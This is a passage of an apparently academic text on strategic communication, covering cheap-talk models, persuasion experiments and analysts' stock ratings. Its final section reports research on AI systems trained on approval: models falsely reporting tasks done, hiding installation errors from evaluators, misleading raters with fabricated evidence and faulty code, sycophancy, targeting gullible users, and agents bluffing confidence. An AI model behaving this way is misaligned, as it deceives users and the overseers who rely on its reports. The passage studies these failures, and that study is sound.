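- **The entrepreneur has had the same chance of success all along.** All five companies count, and the estimate for the sixth is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57 per cent.
- **The entrepreneur changed after the second failure.** Only the last three count, and the estimate is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 per cent.

Suppose the first story is true and the investor accepts whichever story makes the record more likely. The chance of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60, or 1.7 per cent, under the first story. Under the second, it is 1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes, or 8.3 per cent. The false story makes the record five times as likely, so an entrepreneur who wants the money will tell it and the investor will believe it.

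The investor forgets that the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing the results. The change could have come after any of the first four companies. If each point is equally likely, the probability of the record given some change is 3.8 per cent. That is a little over twice its probability under the true story, rather than five times. An investor who thinks that fewer than three in ten entrepreneurs ever change like this should still prefer the true story.

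A story must also agree with what the receiver already believes. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an investor thinks that 20 per cent of mutual funds are good, and that good funds have high returns in 75 per cent of years and bad ones in 25 per cent. High returns then have a probability of 35 per cent, and a fund that has just had them is good with probability 43 per cent. A broker who claims that high returns prove a fund is good will fail, because high returns would then occur only 20 per cent of the time, which fits worse than what the investor already thinks. The most the broker can achieve is

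0.20/0.35 = 57 per cent

which is the starting belief divided by the probability of the facts under the investor's own explanation. The less likely that explanation makes the facts, the further a persuader can move the investor. This is why more data may not protect people. A long and erratic record is improbable under any simple account, and it offers more places to claim that something changed.

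Competition between persuaders who supply interpretations does not bring out the truth either. If a prosecutor and a defence lawyer can each offer any interpretation of the evidence, the jury settles on stories that make the evidence unsurprising, and gives the verdict it would have given without that evidence. If the lawyers instead compete by designing evidence for a rational jury, the jury learns the whole truth.

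These results depend on people judging stories by fit. *Strategic communication of narratives* (Bauch and Foerster, 2024) cites an experiment by Barron and Fries (2023) as support. In the experiment, fit was one of the main things that made a story persuasive, and participants used this to tailor stories to their own advantage.

### Explaining part of a message

In *Strategic Interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2019) study a sender who explains only the favourable parts of a message. To apply their model to the judge, suppose a forensic file contains three coded results that the judge cannot read without help. All three are positive if the defendant is guilty, but exactly one is positive if the defendant is innocent, and it is equally likely to be any of the three.

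The prosecutor's expert explains only one positive result. The expert accurately tells the judge that this result is positive for every guilty defendant and for a third of innocent ones. The judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7/3), or 56 per cent, and convicts. Since every file has at least one positive result, the judge convicts every defendant. Anyone who could read the whole file would know that mixed results come only from innocent people.

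With one result in the file, the prosecutor can convict at most the usual 60 per cent of defendants. With two results the maximum is 90 per cent, and with three it is 100 per cent. With three results, the prosecutor does not need commitment, because the prosecutor would not want to change any file.

Eliaz and colleagues also mix naive receivers with sophisticated ones who understand the whole file. If half of all judges are naive, the prosecutor does best when one in seven innocent defendants has three positive results and the other innocent defendants have one. Naive judges still convict everyone. Sophisticated judges convict only when all three results are positive, which is true of 30 guilty and 10 innocent defendants out of 100. They therefore get 90 verdicts right instead of the usual 70, so they benefit from the presence of naive judges, as they do with exaggeration. But once fewer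 than a third of judges are naive, the prosecutor designs the file for the sophisticated ones, and the naive judges also get 70 verdicts right. Naive receivers therefore do better here when they are rare, whereas with an exaggerating sender they do worse.

### A listener who knows the narrator's bias

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's investor never asks why the entrepreneur prefers one story, whereas Bauch and Foerster assume the receiver does. In their model, the sender knows which story is true, and the receiver knows the sender's bias and works out which stories the sender would tell depending on which one is true.

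In the entrepreneur example, suppose that only the two stories are possible and that an adviser knows the true one but wants the investor's estimate to be too high by b. If the entrepreneur has not changed, the true story leads the investor to an estimate of 57 per cent and the false one to 80 per cent. If b is below about 11 percentage points, the true story brings the estimate closer to what the adviser wants, so the investor can safely believe whichever story the adviser tells. If b is larger, the adviser claims that the entrepreneur changed whether or not it is true, and an investor who knows this learns nothing from the claim.

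That investor still has to choose an estimate. If the investor falls back on the better-fitting story, the estimate will be 80 per cent anyway, so knowing about the bias does not help. An investor who instead tries to keep the worst possible error small will choose about 68 per cent.

With more stories, the sender reveals only which group of neighbouring stories contains the true one, much as in the Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. Bauch and Foerster show that the sender has less power over this receiver than over a naive one. But the receiver sometimes does better by being naive, because the sender can then communicate distinctions between stories that help them both.

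General suspicion is less effective than working out what the sender would say. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider receivers who require an interpretation to fit the data better when the persuader's interests differ from their own. These receivers tend to respond less to all data, including data the persuader has interpreted correctly, and they can still accept a misleading interpretation that fits well enough.

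## How naive people are in experiments and markets

When a sender exaggerates, each naive receiver loses more if naive receivers are rare, so it matters whether the naive share α is closer to a tenth or a half. Theory cannot determine α, so economists have looked for evidence by paying people to play the Crawford–Sobel game in a laboratory and by studying how investors trade after an analyst recommends a stock. They have found naive receivers in both settings, but also found that believing a message is often reasonable, which makes naive receivers hard to count.

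### Playing the cheap-talk game for money

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) ran the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's theory in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*. The sender saw a state from 1 to 4 and sent a message, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 4. As the two players' preferences moved apart, the action matched the state less often, as the theory predicts. But on such a short scale it is hard to tell how far receivers trusted the messages. A receiver who ignores every message does equally well choosing 2 or 3. If that receiver happens to choose 2 after hearing "2" and 3 after hearing "3", those choices look the same as the choices of a receiver who believes the messages.

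Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, used a longer scale. The state x was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely, and the receiver could choose any whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned 110 points when their action equalled x, and fewer the further it was from x. Senders earned 110 when the receiver's action equalled x + b. The players, mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles, switched between the two roles at random and never met the same partner twice. Everybody knew b and could look up both players' payoffs in a table. After each round, both players saw the true state.

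The next table gives the correlations Cai and Wang measured, with the prediction of the most informative equilibrium in brackets. A correlation of 1 means the two numbers rise exactly in line with each other, and 0 means they have no such link.

| Bias b | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.88 (1.00) |
| 1.2 | 0.90 (0.75) | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.83 (0.87) |
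| 2 | 0.73 (0.50) | 0.79 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.71) |
| 4 | 0.39 (0.00) | 0.54 (0.00) | 0.21 (0.00) |

All three correlations fall as the bias grows, as the theory predicts. But for every bias above 0.5, the messages were more informative than the theory allows, and receivers relied on them more than it allows. Economists call this overcommunication, and experiments have found it repeatedly since. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of experiments offer little or no support for the intervals in Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium. Senders instead seem to add something to the true number.

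The word overstates how honest senders were. With b = 4, half the length of the scale, senders sent the highest message, 9, in 332 of 580 rounds (57 per cent). When the true state was below 9, the number the receiver got was correct only about one time in six. The messages were informative mainly because senders who saw low states were less likely to send a 9. Senders who saw a 9 reported it 83 per cent of the time, while those who saw a 1 claimed a 9 only 22 per cent of the time.

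### Belief that the evidence supports

With b = 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the receiver chooses 5 whatever the message. Cai and Wang's receivers did not do this, but their senders were not babbling either, so the receivers were not necessarily naive. Testing whether they believed too much requires comparing their choices after each message with the actual states in which it was sent.

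| Message (b = 4) | Times sent | Average state | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Receivers who heard "9" were right to go above 5, since the state averaged about 6 when the message was "9". Their average action was 6.6, which is too high but well below 9. Over all 580 rounds, receivers' actions averaged 0.64 above the state, while senders wanted them to be 4 above it.

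The average state in the table was lower after a message of 5 than after a 3, because many senders who said "5" had seen a 1 and added the bias of 4. Chen's model of honest senders and naive receivers allows for such reversals, where the best response to a higher message is a lower action. The receivers instead chose slightly higher actions after a 5, but there were so few messages of either kind that they could hardly have noticed the reversal.

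The payoffs show what the excess belief cost. In the longest session, which had 31 rounds at b = 4, Cai and Wang calculated what different sorts of receiver could expect to earn against the senders who were actually there:

- 58 points for one who believed every message
- 72 for one who ignored every message and chose 5
- 77 for one who knew the senders' habits and responded to them in the best way

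The real receivers averaged 66 points. They would have done better to ignore the messages, even though someone who could interpret them correctly would have gained about 5 points a round from them. A receiver who believes the messages falls 52 points short of the maximum of 110. About 33 of those points are lost to information destruction, since even the best reader of the messages loses them, and the other 18 or so are lost to exploitation.

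Carelessness could explain part of this without any naivety. Cai and Wang fitted a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which players have correct beliefs about each other but sometimes pick a worse option, though less often when the mistake would lose them more. The fitted model produces correlations of 0.33 between state and message and 0.40 between message and action, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 in that session. So players who make mistakes but have correct beliefs about each other would also overcommunicate. But the model does not reproduce the senders' earnings. It predicts that senders earn about 24 points a round, less than the 29 they would get from babbling, and they actually earned 37. Credulous receivers could give senders that advantage, but receivers' random mistakes would not.

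Cai and Wang also tested whether receivers trusted senders simply because they knew the answer. In another session, the computer gave the sender a random number instead of the true state one time in ten. Receivers could see that this made the sender less of an expert, but overcommunication stayed about the same.

### Counting the levels

To estimate how many people were naive, Cai and Wang sorted the 32 players of the long session by level of reasoning. Level 0 again means taking messages literally. At b = 4, a level-2 receiver expects every sender to say "9" and therefore always chooses 5, as a receiver in the babbling equilibrium does. Cai and Wang assigned a player to a type if more than 60 per cent of that player's choices were within one step of the type's prediction.

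Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, made a similar estimate for senders, using states from 1 to 5, biases of 0, 1 and 2, and 45 rounds with fixed roles. "Sophisticated" in the table means responding optimally to how the other players actually behaved.

| Type | Receivers, Cai and Wang | Senders, Cai and Wang | Senders, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0: believes, or tells the truth | 9% | 6% | 18% |
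| Level 1 | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| Level 2 or equilibrium | 34% | 31% | 43% |
| Sophisticated | 28% | 13% | 14% |
| Unclassified | 19% | 25% | – |

Only the first column measures naive receivers directly, and it is based on three people. Two of them also told the truth when they were senders. The third, as a sender, usually sent "9" whatever the state, but still believed other people's messages. Jin and colleagues similarly found that people who withheld low numbers themselves failed to account for others doing the same.

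Three out of 32 is a low estimate of α, since some of the unclassified players may have been credulous part of the time. Still, it is well below what the experiments on silence suggest, where receivers guessed roughly as if two in five of them were fully naive. The games differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the gap makes sense because a boast, unlike silence, reminds the listener that somebody is trying to sell something.

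The shares of senders do not measure how many people are credulous. A level-1 sender expects to be believed but may be wrong, so if a quarter of senders reason this way, it follows only that many people think others are credulous.

Wang and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten senders to see whether the levels reflect how people think. The screen showed a table of payoffs with one row for each possible state. Senders spent about five times as long on the row for the true state as on any other, though the receiver could not know which row that was. They seem to have had trouble imagining the game from the view of someone without their information. Level-1 senders mostly looked at the payoffs for the honest action x and for x + b, while level-2 senders often looked one step further. Wang and colleagues had classed six of the senders as level 1 or 2 from their messages, and the eye movements of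 five of them indicated the same level.

The senders' pupils also widened as they sent a false message, by about 2 per cent for each step of exaggeration. Either guilt or mental effort could cause this. Wang and colleagues lean towards effort, because senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs, and so could see the harm, exaggerated more. If working out a profitable lie is hard, some senders will tell the truth because it is easier, and receivers who know this can reasonably give a message some weight.

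The difficulty of the game affects both senders and receivers. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment in Taiwan and again found overcommunication. When the same people played a simpler game with three states, their behaviour came closer to equilibrium. Some of what looks like a trusting character is therefore probably difficulty with an unfamiliar calculation.

### Small and large investors

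Students who play for an hour have little reason to study the sender's motives, but investors have more, and the conflict of interest in share research was widely known. Malmendier and Shanthikumar could not see who made each trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so they inferred this from the trade's size. They treated trades of up to $20,000 as individuals' and trades above $50,000 as institutions', and left out those in between. They took these limits from earlier research on three months of trading in 1990 and 1991 for which the traders' identities were on record.

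Trade size is an imperfect proxy for investor type, but a check supports it. Institutions increased their share of a company in quarters when large trades leaned towards buying, and reduced it in quarters when small trades leaned towards buying. An institution that splits a big order into small trades would be counted in the wrong group, but this would make the two groups look more alike, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

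Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured the response to a recommendation by looking at which side of each trade had demanded immediate execution. They subtracted seller-initiated trades from buyer-initiated ones, divided the difference by the total, and compared the result with what was normal for that stock in that year. For analysts with no underwriting tie to the company, the responses on the day of the recommendation and the day after were as follows.

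| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear response | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No clear response |
| Sell or strong sell | Sell | Sell |

Large traders read every rating as if it were one grade lower, while small traders took ratings literally. The discount was sensible because fewer than 5% of recommendations were "sell" or "strong sell". Large traders sold after a downgrade to "hold", but an upgrade to "hold" had no significant effect on their trading. Small traders distinguished much less between the two.

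An investor who took the ratings literally would have bought after every buy or strong buy and sold after every sell or strong sell. Over the following year, this investor would have trailed the market by 4.5 per cent when following unaffiliated analysts and by 17.8 per cent when following affiliated ones. The gap between the two overstates the harm done by affiliation, because affiliated analysts cover companies that have recently issued shares, and such companies often do badly. Among recent issuers alone, the investor would have earned 11.5 per cent by following affiliated analysts and 13.8 per cent by following unaffiliated ones. Buying all the recent issuers, regardless of ratings, would have earned 15.8 per cent.

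Small traders may have lacked information rather than judgement, since a busy person might reasonably not take the time to find out which bank underwrote a company's shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar answer that investors who cannot tell which analysts are affiliated should discount all of them a little, which small traders did not do. They add that some research firms never underwrite anything and are easy to recognise as independent. A rational investor short of time could have followed those firms, but small traders showed no unusual response to them.

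This answer assumes that small traders knew how rare sell ratings were. Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that people who react so strongly to recommendations must have noticed. But an investor who looks up one company and finds one "buy" has not seen the other 19 ratings, and could understand analysts' motives without knowing that sell ratings are rare. However, free websites at the time already showed a company's average rating next to the average for its industry.

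Small investors did not start buying after a "hold", and they sold after a "sell". Neither reaction fits the explanation that a recommendation only draws attention to a share and small investors buy what they notice.

The large traders may also have had better access rather than better judgement. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, point to research that finds analysts passing useful information to a small circle of fund managers through social networks. Blodget told an institutional client by e-mail what was wrong with the GoTo rating, so the client did not have to infer it. A trader who already has the analyst's real opinion will ignore the published one, which looks just like sophistication in the trading records. The case that small traders were naive does not depend on comparing them with large traders, since they took the ratings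 literally and lost money by buying on them.

### Inflated words that deceive nobody

If everyone had read "buy" as "hold", the ratings would have been inflated but harmless. *Communication in context*, by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, reports something similar in a game about promises. A sender first made a non-binding promise to give the receiver a certain number of dollars. The receiver then chose whether to play. If the receiver declined, each got $2. If the receiver agreed, the sender got $10 to divide in any way. In a second version, two senders made promises and the receiver could play with only one of them.

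Competition raised the average promise in the laboratory from $4.90 to $5.90, but the amounts senders handed over hardly changed. Receivers expected about the same amounts as before and were about as willing to play, so they had neither taken the higher promises literally nor become more distrustful.

When a sender had no rival, promises of $6 were rare, and more than half of them ended with the receiver getting nothing. With two competing senders, such promises were common, and fewer than one in five ended that way. Casella and colleagues found that receivers who heard "6" from one of two competitors most often expected $5, and that their expectations as a whole were statistically indistinguishable from those of receivers who heard "5" from a sender with no rival.

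They explain the change with a model in which some senders always keep their word and the others never do. Without a rival, an honest sender can get the receiver to agree by promising 5 and has no reason to promise more, so a higher promise looks suspicious. With a rival, an honest sender might promise 6 to win the receiver over, so that promise no longer looks suspicious. Receivers still did not find promises of 7 persuasive. These made up a fifth of all offers under competition and led to low payments.

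Casella and colleagues asked receivers what they expected and compared that with what they got. If they had instead counted every unkept promise as a lie and every receiver who agreed to play as a believer, they would have wrongly concluded that competition made senders more deceitful and left receivers as gullible as before. Participants in the laboratory got no feedback between rounds, so receivers must have brought their understanding of competitive promises with them. That understanding may not be equally common everywhere. In a short online version, with $1 to divide instead of $10, 44 per cent of receivers who were promised 60 cents by one of two competitors expected the full 60 cents.

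### Receivers who trust too little

Some people err in the other direction. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) asked receivers to guess whether a hidden pot was blue or red. In each of several rounds, an adviser drew balls from the pot and recommended a colour. Three in five of the balls matched the pot's colour. Some advisers earned money when the guess was right, some when it was blue, and some when it was red. Receivers did not know which type of adviser they had, but they knew that the blue and red biases were equally likely.

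A receiver with no other information should always follow the recommendation. Suppose that half of advisers are unbiased and that the adviser has drawn one ball. An unbiased adviser is then right 60 per cent of the time and a biased one 50 per cent, so following the recommendation is right 55 per cent of the time and doing the opposite 45 per cent. Participants followed the advice only about 75 per cent of the time, which in this example would reduce their success rate to 52.5 per cent.

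The refusals had a pattern, which suggests that carelessness was not the only cause. People followed advice less when the adviser had changed colour since the last round or had repeated the same colour many times. Kamijo and colleagues think that receivers took a change as a sign of ignorance and repetition as a sign of bias. Distrusting changes is harder to defend, because in this game's equilibrium a biased adviser never changes colour. An adviser who does must therefore be honest, though the change also means that the evidence was nearly balanced. Participants followed an automated adviser more often than a human one.

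In some sessions the receivers could draw balls of their own. In theory this might have made them worse off by giving them grounds to reject good advice. Kamijo and colleagues found that the share of correct guesses did not fall, and that the extra draws helped receivers recognise wrong advice.

Cai and Wang's receivers chose too high an action on average, but some believed every message, some ignored informative messages and some discounted messages too much, so a single α cannot describe them all. After a message of 7, receivers chose 1, 2 or 3 more than a third of the time, although the average state was about 4.

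### Whether experience helps

Receivers did not become warier over the 31 rounds of Cai and Wang's long session. The correlation between message and action was 0.50 in the first five rounds and 0.56 in the last six. The credulous players kept believing the messages, although they could have earned about 13 points more per round by ignoring them all. Wang and colleagues found that play moved slightly towards equilibrium over 45 rounds.

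Cai and Wang contrast their result with a 2001 experiment by Blume and colleagues, in which receivers became less gullible. That game lasted 60 rounds, each player met the same opponent about ten times, and after every round everybody saw a summary of what the other pairs had done. Cai and Wang's players saw only their own results. A player who was the receiver in half of the 31 rounds would have heard "9" about nine times, followed by states that ranged over the whole scale, and so few cases make the right discount hard to work out. A small investor has even poorer evidence, since a share can fall for many reasons unrelated to the analyst.

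Senders learn too. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with private motives report to one receiver. The senders exaggerated from the start and exaggerated more as the game went on, until communication broke down. A receiver who had learned to subtract 0.2 from every claim would again guess too high once senders began to add 0.3.

When the same two people interact repeatedly, the receiver can judge the sender by past messages, and the sender has a reason to be honest for a while. In an early version of the eye-tracking experiment, partners stayed together for the whole session. A third of the senders consistently told the truth, and messages were more informative than when partners changed. Trusting such a sender can be sensible as long as more rounds remain. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025), which combines a computer model with an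 online experiment, concludes that attempts to deceive quickly undermine trust, but that a sender can build trust with true messages and exploit it later.

How much a receiver should trust an adviser with a good record therefore depends on how a dishonest adviser would have behaved. Suppose half of all advisers are always honest, and a receiver has checked nine messages from one adviser and found them all true. If dishonest advisers lie at random half the time, each has a 1 in 512 chance of producing this record, so the receiver can be 99.8 per cent sure that the adviser is honest. If dishonest advisers instead tell the truth nine times in order to lie on the tenth, every adviser has the same record, and the chance that the tenth message is true is still one half.

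## How AI reports come to be slanted, and what the slant costs

An AI system can send slanted messages even if nobody wants it to. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict text. Developers then commonly train them on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People grade or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. The evaluator is a receiver, and any gap between what evaluators approve of and what is true acts as the model's bias.

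Businesses have their own reasons to reward AI models for users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that thumbs-up ratings are free to collect and that satisfied users come back more often. In Ottaviani's model of financial advice, a fund company slanted the advice by paying a commission. Rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings can have the same effect, even if nobody intended it.

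### Grading the report instead of the work

Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task 60 per cent of the time and reports "done" or "failed" after each attempt. The evaluator reads only the report and gives 1 mark for "done" and 0 for "failed". Honest reporting earns 0.6 marks on average, while always saying "done" earns 1, so training favours always saying "done". This does not improve the work, and it makes the report useless. An honest "done" would show that the task had succeeded, but when every report is "done", the chance of success is 60 per cent whether or not the evaluator reads it.

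Giving credit for admitting failure does not solve this. If "failed" earns half a mark, honest reporting averages 0.8, which is less than 1. If both reports earn full marks, training does not favor honesty. An evaluator who wants to reward honesty needs information about the work itself.

An AI system can learn to give slanted reports without a model of the evaluator. During training, it may say "done" after a failure, perhaps by chance. If that answer scores well, training makes such answers more common. The sender in textbook models works out what the receiver will believe, whereas training can find what persuades the receiver by trial and error. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then skip it, a failure that a reward based on text alone cannot discourage.

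### An evaluator who sees part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an evaluator who sees only part of what happened and has a fixed belief about the rest. The evaluator scores each piece of work by its average value under that belief. Training therefore maximises how good the work looks to the evaluator, which may differ from how good it is.

In one example, an assistant is supposed to install software, and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log. If the log contains nothing about the software, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or it may have failed and hidden the error.

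Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, no attempt 0 and a visible failure −1. A hidden failure is worth −2 because the user does not know that anything needs repair. Installation succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the evaluator thinks that a silent log hides a failure one time in ten. The evaluator therefore gives a silent log a mark of −0.2.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average mark |
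|---|---|---|
| Installs and leaves errors visible | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| Does not try | 0.00 | −0.20 |

Training selects the assistant that hides its errors, although the user would be better off with one that did nothing. Leaving errors visible gets a higher rating only if the evaluator thinks that more than half of the logs showing no errors come from runs where something failed.

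Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant earns a higher mark than the best behaviour would, and the evaluator overestimates it by more. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which the assistant does worse work to avoid being underestimated. For example, some software logs nothing when it installs correctly. If the evaluator suspects that an empty log means the assistant skipped the job, training may favour a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. They prove that the best-marked behaviour must show at least one of these faults if it differs from the best behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

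An evaluator with a fixed belief, even one that includes some suspicion, is credulous in Kartik and colleagues' sense, because the belief does not change when the assistant's behaviour does. The problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly. In the example, such an evaluator would read every silent log from an error-hiding assistant as a failure, and the average mark would fall to its true value of −0.2. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The evaluator would also have to keep up with an assistant whose behaviour changes throughout training.

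Another possible remedy is to tell the training algorithm what the evaluator can see and believes. In three of four small tests, this produced the best behaviour where ordinary training had not, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth test, it was impossible to infer from the evaluator's verdicts how much they disliked having errors hidden, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors.

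*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such training on human evaluators, using models small by today's standards. One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly. They assessed the models before and after training on three different rewards. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

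| Task | What the reward imitated | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | Chatbot users' general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Evaluators' simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. After training, the first model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The second wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed every test the evaluators tried. One of these passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58 per cent, and its fault was easy to find.

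The evaluators had little time and might have caught more errors if they had had longer. But they did not become careless, since they spent slightly more time on the programs written after training. The problem came from the reward rather than from training as such, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

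### A slant that follows the user

Raters may prefer answers that agree with the person asking. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training on such preferences can make a model more likely to agree. In their idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β · reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A higher β means that training favours high-reward answers more strongly.

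Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model would agree with it 20 per cent of the time. Every answer that agrees scores 1 point higher than every answer that corrects the user. In the standard model of how raters compare answers, a 1-point gap means they choose the agreeing answer 73 per cent of the time. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by e^β.

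| Training pressure β | Chance of agreeing with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 83% |

Training cannot amplify an answer the model would never have given, so the effect is weakest where the model already gave the correct answer almost every time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. Training on approval can therefore make a model more truthful where raters value being corrected. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the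 slant is worse when people grade answers to their own questions, because they hold the misconception behind the question. If so, training on ratings from users would be riskier than training on ratings from independent evaluators.

This slant has no fixed direction. Two users with opposite beliefs can each be told they are right, and neither could correct the answer by subtracting a constant b.

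Williams and colleagues found that a model can also learn to target the users on whom a slant works. They trained a model on feedback from simulated users, some of whom approved when it encouraged their harmful plans. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving appropriate advice to everyone else. Standard sycophancy tests often found little wrong with models trained this way. The simulation may have made these users too easy to recognise, because their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

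In the textbook model with a mixed audience, the sender can't tell who is naive, so it exaggerates more to make up for the sophisticated receivers who discount its message. If it could tell them apart, it would stop doing this, and naive receivers would be better off while sophisticated ones would learn less. This result depends on the sender having an ideal action that it does not want to overshoot. A chatbot trained on approval has no such limit if stronger encouragement always earns more approval.

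### Known and unknown bias

If an AI system's bias is known, its reports can be easy to correct. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each model saw the state x, its bias b and the payoff rule, and wrote one message. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that the sender will reveal only an interval containing x, but the models typically reported x + b, so a receiver who knew b could subtract it. When b was 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of x + b. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise the payoff made little difference.

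Crawford's level-1 sender, who expects the receiver to believe the message, also reports x + b. A receiver who knows b can subtract it and learn x. Even a receiver who believes the report loses less than a sophisticated receiver would in the most informative Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

Lack of ability only partly explains why the models failed to use intervals. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four models built for step-by-step reasoning often named a correct one, and the other four never did. But naming intervals usually increased the sender's loss, because the simulated receiver had already learned to decode exact reports. The experiment therefore cannot show what the models would do if vague reports reduced the sender's loss.

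Outside the laboratory, the user rarely knows b, and if the bias came from training, the developer may not know it either. It may not even be clear whether the system is biased. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example in which a false report agrees with everything the decision-maker can check. Doctors know that 40 per cent of patients need a treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, and treating one who does not is worth −1. An AI system examines a trait that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. In truth, everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does.

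A misaligned system could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment but two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, the overall share the doctors expect, so they notice nothing wrong. They treat the whole larger group and lose 0.6 per patient in the population, whereas an honest report would have gained them 0.4. Suppose the system reports truthfully with probability p and otherwise sends this false report. Believing the report is then better than treating nobody only when 0.4p exceeds 0.6(1 − p), that is, when p is above 0.6.

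Even if the user interprets everything correctly, a misaligned system may be of limited help. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a receiver who guesses the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The AI system knows the answers and designs its signals to get as many guesses of "yes" as possible. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the receiver's expected score is at most one and a half times what it would be without the system. If the answers are statistically independent, the receiver gains nothing, just as the judge got 70 verdicts right with or without the prosecutor's investigation.

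### The Confidence Game

Users often have to decide whether to give a task to an AI system, and may rely on its stated confidence. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model this decision with an AI agent that earns a fee each time the user delegates. In their experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. Users who do the task themselves always succeed but spend effort worth 0.5. The fee for delegating is 0.1, and the agent succeeds 85 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 15 per cent on hard ones. Only the agent knows whether the task is easy or hard, and it reports either high or low confidence.

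The user therefore gets 0.5 by doing the task themselves, 0.75 on average by delegating an easy one and 0.05 by delegating a hard one. Delegating a hard task by mistake loses the user 0.45, nearly twice the 0.25 gained by correctly delegating an easy one. Delegating makes sense only if the chance of success is at least 60 per cent.

The game has two rounds. Some agents are honest, while strategic ones report whatever earns them the most in fees. Agents also differ in ability, and a more able agent finds more of its tasks easy. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, but learns about both from its reports and, after delegating, from the result.

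Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, they would take a report of high confidence to mean that the task was easy, and would blame any failure on bad luck, since 15 per cent of easy tasks fail anyway. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

How often the agent bluffs depends on what it could lose. Let δ be the weight it puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next one. If its reputation would not survive a failure, a bluff on a hard task gains δ · 0.1 and has an 85 per cent chance of losing (1 − δ) · 0.1. Bluffing on every hard task then pays if

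δ > 0.85 · (1 − δ), or δ > 0.46.

At lower values of δ, the agent still bluffs sometimes, because if it never bluffed, the user would again blame failures on bad luck. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, no matter how much it cares about the next fee.

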